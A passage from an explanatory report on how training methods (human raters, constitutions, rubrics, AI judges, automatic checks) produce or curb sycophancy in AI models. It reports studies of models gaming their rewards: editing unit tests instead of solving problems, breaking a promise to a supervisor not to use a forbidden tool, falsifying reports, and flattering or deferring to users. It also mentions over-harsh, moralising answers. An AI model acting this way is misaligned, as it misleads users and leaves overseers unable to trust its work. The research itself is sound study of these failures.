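| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | The same visitors | Vote between answers, usually from two different models |
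| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Unclear | Choose among four answers, for a study of diverse values |

The entry for HH-RLHF is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say its crowd workers chose answers as if they had written the requests, but Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface in which annotators held the conversations themselves. Even if the HH-RLHF workers wrote their own prompts, they were paid to do so and may not have believed what they wrote.

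Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture best. Its voters bring their own questions, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Their overall preference for agreement was also greater for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), whereas in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). This may be because people want support more when the problem is their own.

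However, the comparison can't establish that authorship makes the difference. The datasets also differ in their raters, prompts, instructions and answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the contrast to these differences. Across all claims, HH-RLHF shows a slightly larger preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena. If HH-RLHF's workers did write their own prompts, then two datasets with the same arrangement gave very different results on invalid moral claims, and authorship alone cannot explain the pattern.

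A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people to write prompts about things they believe, show the same pairs of answers to the writers and to strangers, and count how often each group chooses an answer that endorses a false claim. If the writers did so much more often, developers would have a good reason to give factual disputes to strangers. They would still need the writers' opinions on other matters, since a stranger cannot tell whether a recipe suits the writer's kitchen or whether a letter sounds like them.

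## Whether AI judges, written principles and automatic checks avoid the problem

If raters are the main source of sycophancy, a developer should be able to reduce it by training without them. An AI judge can compare answers using written principles or score them against a rubric. For some tasks, a program can check whether the answer is correct.

| Source of the reward | What does the scoring | What people still supply |
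|---|---|---|
| Written principles | An AI judge compares two answers | The principles and, in the original method, all ratings of helpfulness |
| Rubric | An AI judge scores each criterion | The criteria and weights, or the principles behind them |
| Automatic check | A program | The task, and the right answer or the tests |

Replacing human raters doesn't change what optimisation does, because the amplification theorem of Shapira and colleagues holds for any reward. It does change who is responsible for a bias. A learned reward that favours agreement reflects its raters, but if a unit test or proof checker rewards the wrong thing, whoever specified it made a mistake.

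### Judging by a written constitution

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method Anthropic developed to make a model harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. A helpful assistant answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer in light of a written principle and rewrite it. They do this four times, each time drawing a principle at random from a set of 16. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

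The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and another language model judges which is better according to a principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probability the judge assigns to each answer replaces the share of human raters who preferred it, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

People still had a large part in this. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and crowd workers wrote about 42,000 of the harmful prompts. The reward model was trained on both 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness by crowd workers and 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness by an AI. Raters can easily mistake endorsing a user's error for helpfulness, so their comparisons could still have encouraged sycophancy.

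Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison unfairly favoured the new assistant, because Anthropic had changed its instructions to raters. It had originally asked them simply to choose the more harmless answer, which probably led them to reward evasion. For the final comparison, it told crowd workers to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. Better instructions for the original raters might have narrowed the gap.

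Too much training on the AI judgments also made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly 100% probability to each choice, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this limits the reward difference between the two answers to 0.41, whereas a 99% probability would imply about 4.6.

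Anthropic has used forms of this method on Claude since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them, because it expects reasons to generalise better than rules to unforeseen situations. Claude now uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic has also trained models on AI-written documents that discuss the constitution and resemble pretraining text rather than examples of good answers. It found that these documents improved alignment and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Other developers use similar methods. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers derived its principles from Swiss constitutional values.

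*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training models on written prohibitions should avoid sycophancy, because a judge can decide yes or no whether a response breaks each one, and because prohibitions, unlike preference data, don't link agreement with approval. It also says that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. That was not true of the early versions Sharma and colleagues tested. Claude 1.3 gave way when challenged far more often than GPT-4 did. A ban on endorsing false claims is also harder to apply than a ban on giving weapons instructions, because the judge has to know which claims are false.

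Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The comparison doesn't show how much of this change was due to Claude's constitution.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with several narrower ones. If c₁ to c_k are the judge's scores on k criteria and w₁ to w_k are their weights, the reward is

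r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k

Suppose a rubric for the speech about the Great Wall gives credit for supplying an opening line, pointing out the mistake and encouraging the user. Answer A supplies a line and encourages the user, while answer B supplies a line and points out the mistake. With equal weights, they tie. If encouragement counts double, A scores 3 and B scores 2. A model that had chosen equally between them would then give A more than 99% of the time after exact optimisation at β = 5, even though no rater had preferred A.

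*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check as a rubric with a single criterion, correctness. Rubrics with more criteria let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions whose answers no program can check. Such rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when it reaches the right answer.

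A developer can see what a rubric rewards, which is difficult with an ordinary reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them. Three smaller models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, each ranked sets of answers according to the constitution and scored the same answers on the criteria. The researchers then calculated the criterion weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

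The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but AI judges using it differed on whether to reward it. Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, Qwen's gave it a weight near zero, and GPT-OSS's gave it a negative weight.

Because the weights were visible, Gaebler and colleagues could change them. They trained models to rate poems and mathematical solutions out of five after the user had given an opinion of the work. The more heavily they penalised sycophancy, the less the ratings followed the user's opinion. This also held for arguments, which they had left out of training.

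A rubric can filter out some of the bias in preference data. When researchers altered preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, but rubric-based rewards largely did not. The rubric had a criterion for whether an answer treated people differently because of their sex, but none for which sex it favoured.

These experiments used mild optimisation, in which each model learned from the highest-scoring answer in a fixed set. Gaebler and colleagues warn that stronger training might lead models to exploit scoring errors or shift towards behaviour the rubric doesn't cover, a case of reward bias substitution.

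### Rubrics that ask for kindness

A rubric that sounds harmless can also create a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on an AI judge's scores, without human preference labels. From about 3,600 values observed in conversations with AI, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote a rubric that stressed it, and the researchers paired this with a rubric that played the value down in favour of its opposite. They trained one copy of the model on each rubric.

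After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages on average, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposing rubrics and 37.89% for those trained with a neutral judge. The rate was higher with the rubrics that stressed the value than with the opposing rubrics for all 20 values. The average difference between the two grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, when training stopped.

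The 2.95 points don't show how much sycophancy AI judges usually cause, because the researchers chose the values to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, stressing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it.

Some of the selected rubrics also came close to explicitly rewarding sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", and the user compliance rubric penalised any correction. Even so, these two rubrics each raised inappropriate agreement by only about 4 points compared with their opposites. The largest difference, for supportiveness, was 5.98 points. The study shows one way that judges' instructions can cause sycophancy, but the effects were modest in this small model.

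### How AI judges' biases compare with people's

AI judges can share human raters' faults, as Gemma's preference for sycophancy shows. These faults may come from the human ratings that developers use to partly train many language models, but Gaebler and colleagues did not trace the source of Gemma's preference.

Other faults come from the way a judge uses its instructions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), four AI judges scored sycophancy in answers from Google's Gemini models on a five-point scale. The rubric left points 2 and 4 undefined, and each judge gave those scores in only about 1% to 3% of its votes. Training against such scores might do little to discourage mild flattery, because the judge would often score a mildly flattering answer the same as one with no flattery. A panel of these judges would not solve the problem, since all four used the scale in the same way.

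An AI judge can also pass on a preference that isn't visible in the answers it scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that AI judges now provide much of the reward in later training. Kim and Choi had small language models write lists of invented words or numbers, and gave the judge a favourite animal through instructions or fine-tuning. Each list was scored by how likely the judge itself would have been to write it. The models in training saw none of the judge's instructions, and the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

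In 17 of 46 usable settings, the trained model's preferences shifted towards the judge's favourite animal, compared with a model whose judge had a different favourite. The effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names, and in many settings the model's answers didn't change. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But in further tests, judges that liked undesirable qualities such as rudeness did affect some trained models' answers.

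This experiment deliberately rewarded text that the judge would have written, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary judges favour their own output. Developers can test for this bias by having two models judge each other's answers to questions with known solutions. They can test whether a judge prefers longer answers, as Arena's voters did, by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises.

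Human raters' random mistakes largely cancel out in a large dataset, whereas a single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar answers. However, the judge's errors are easier to investigate, because a developer can rerun it with different instructions or a slightly altered answer. Comparing its judgements with people's is a weaker test, because it can't reveal mistakes that both make.

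### Where automatic checks help

Automatic checks avoid many of these biases. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the output, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Neither rewards a confident tone or a compliment. Developers widely use rewards based on automatic checks for mathematics and programming, and more recently for tasks such as counting objects or reading text in images. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses that all these rewards depend on having a verifiable right answer.

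Even a perfect automatic check can indirectly reward agreeing with users. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct arithmetic, yet training produced strong deference to users because the hints in the prompts were often right. The risk depends on how much the model knows. A model that guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time, so it earns more reward by following users' hints if they are right more often than that. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would lose reward by following users who are right half the time. Developers can therefore discourage deference by training on enough prompts in which the user is wrong.

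A check can also be incomplete, as were the two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the intended question.

### When a model learns to please its grader

A model trained with a grader, an automatic process that scores its answers, might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developer intends whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

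To separate the two, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described the grader as wanting one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed these preferences, then compared the two copies' behaviour.

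They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a single reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They began with coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When users and leadership conflicted, the versions' choices changed comparatively little.

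In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, compared with about 2 in the early one.

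The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model had to falsify reports to succeed.

They also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In a test of coding style, swapping the preferences in the documents moved the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's choice by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points after the unit-test training. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

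The o3 results come from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also do not describe the released model, which had safety training. Fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, the results suggest that training can teach a model to seek a high score from whatever grades it, even a program. A model that had learned this might flatter a human rater and tamper with a unit test for the same reason, although Højmark and colleagues did not test for flattery in conversation.

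### Questions that no check can settle

Automatic checks work best when the task has a right answer, they cover what matters and the model can't alter them. They can help with factual sycophancy, since a developer can reward a model for giving the right answer when the user suggests a wrong one. But no program can establish whether a man who read his partner's messages owes her an apology, or how gently an assistant should tell him if he does.

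An AI judge can give an opinion on such questions, but someone has to decide which opinions to reward. Gaebler and colleagues made models more liberal or more conservative by changing the weights on two criteria, over a range similar to the differences between existing models. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more willing to help with harmful requests. The rubric made these choices visible but could not determine which settings were right.

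Asking the public to choose the principles has some of the same problems as collecting ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people would probably endorse an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy", whether or not they had a considered view of it. They might also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which the paper treats as equivalent. It proposes testing whether people endorse both versions before relying on their answers. Even people who endorse both may disagree about what honesty requires when someone asks for comfort.
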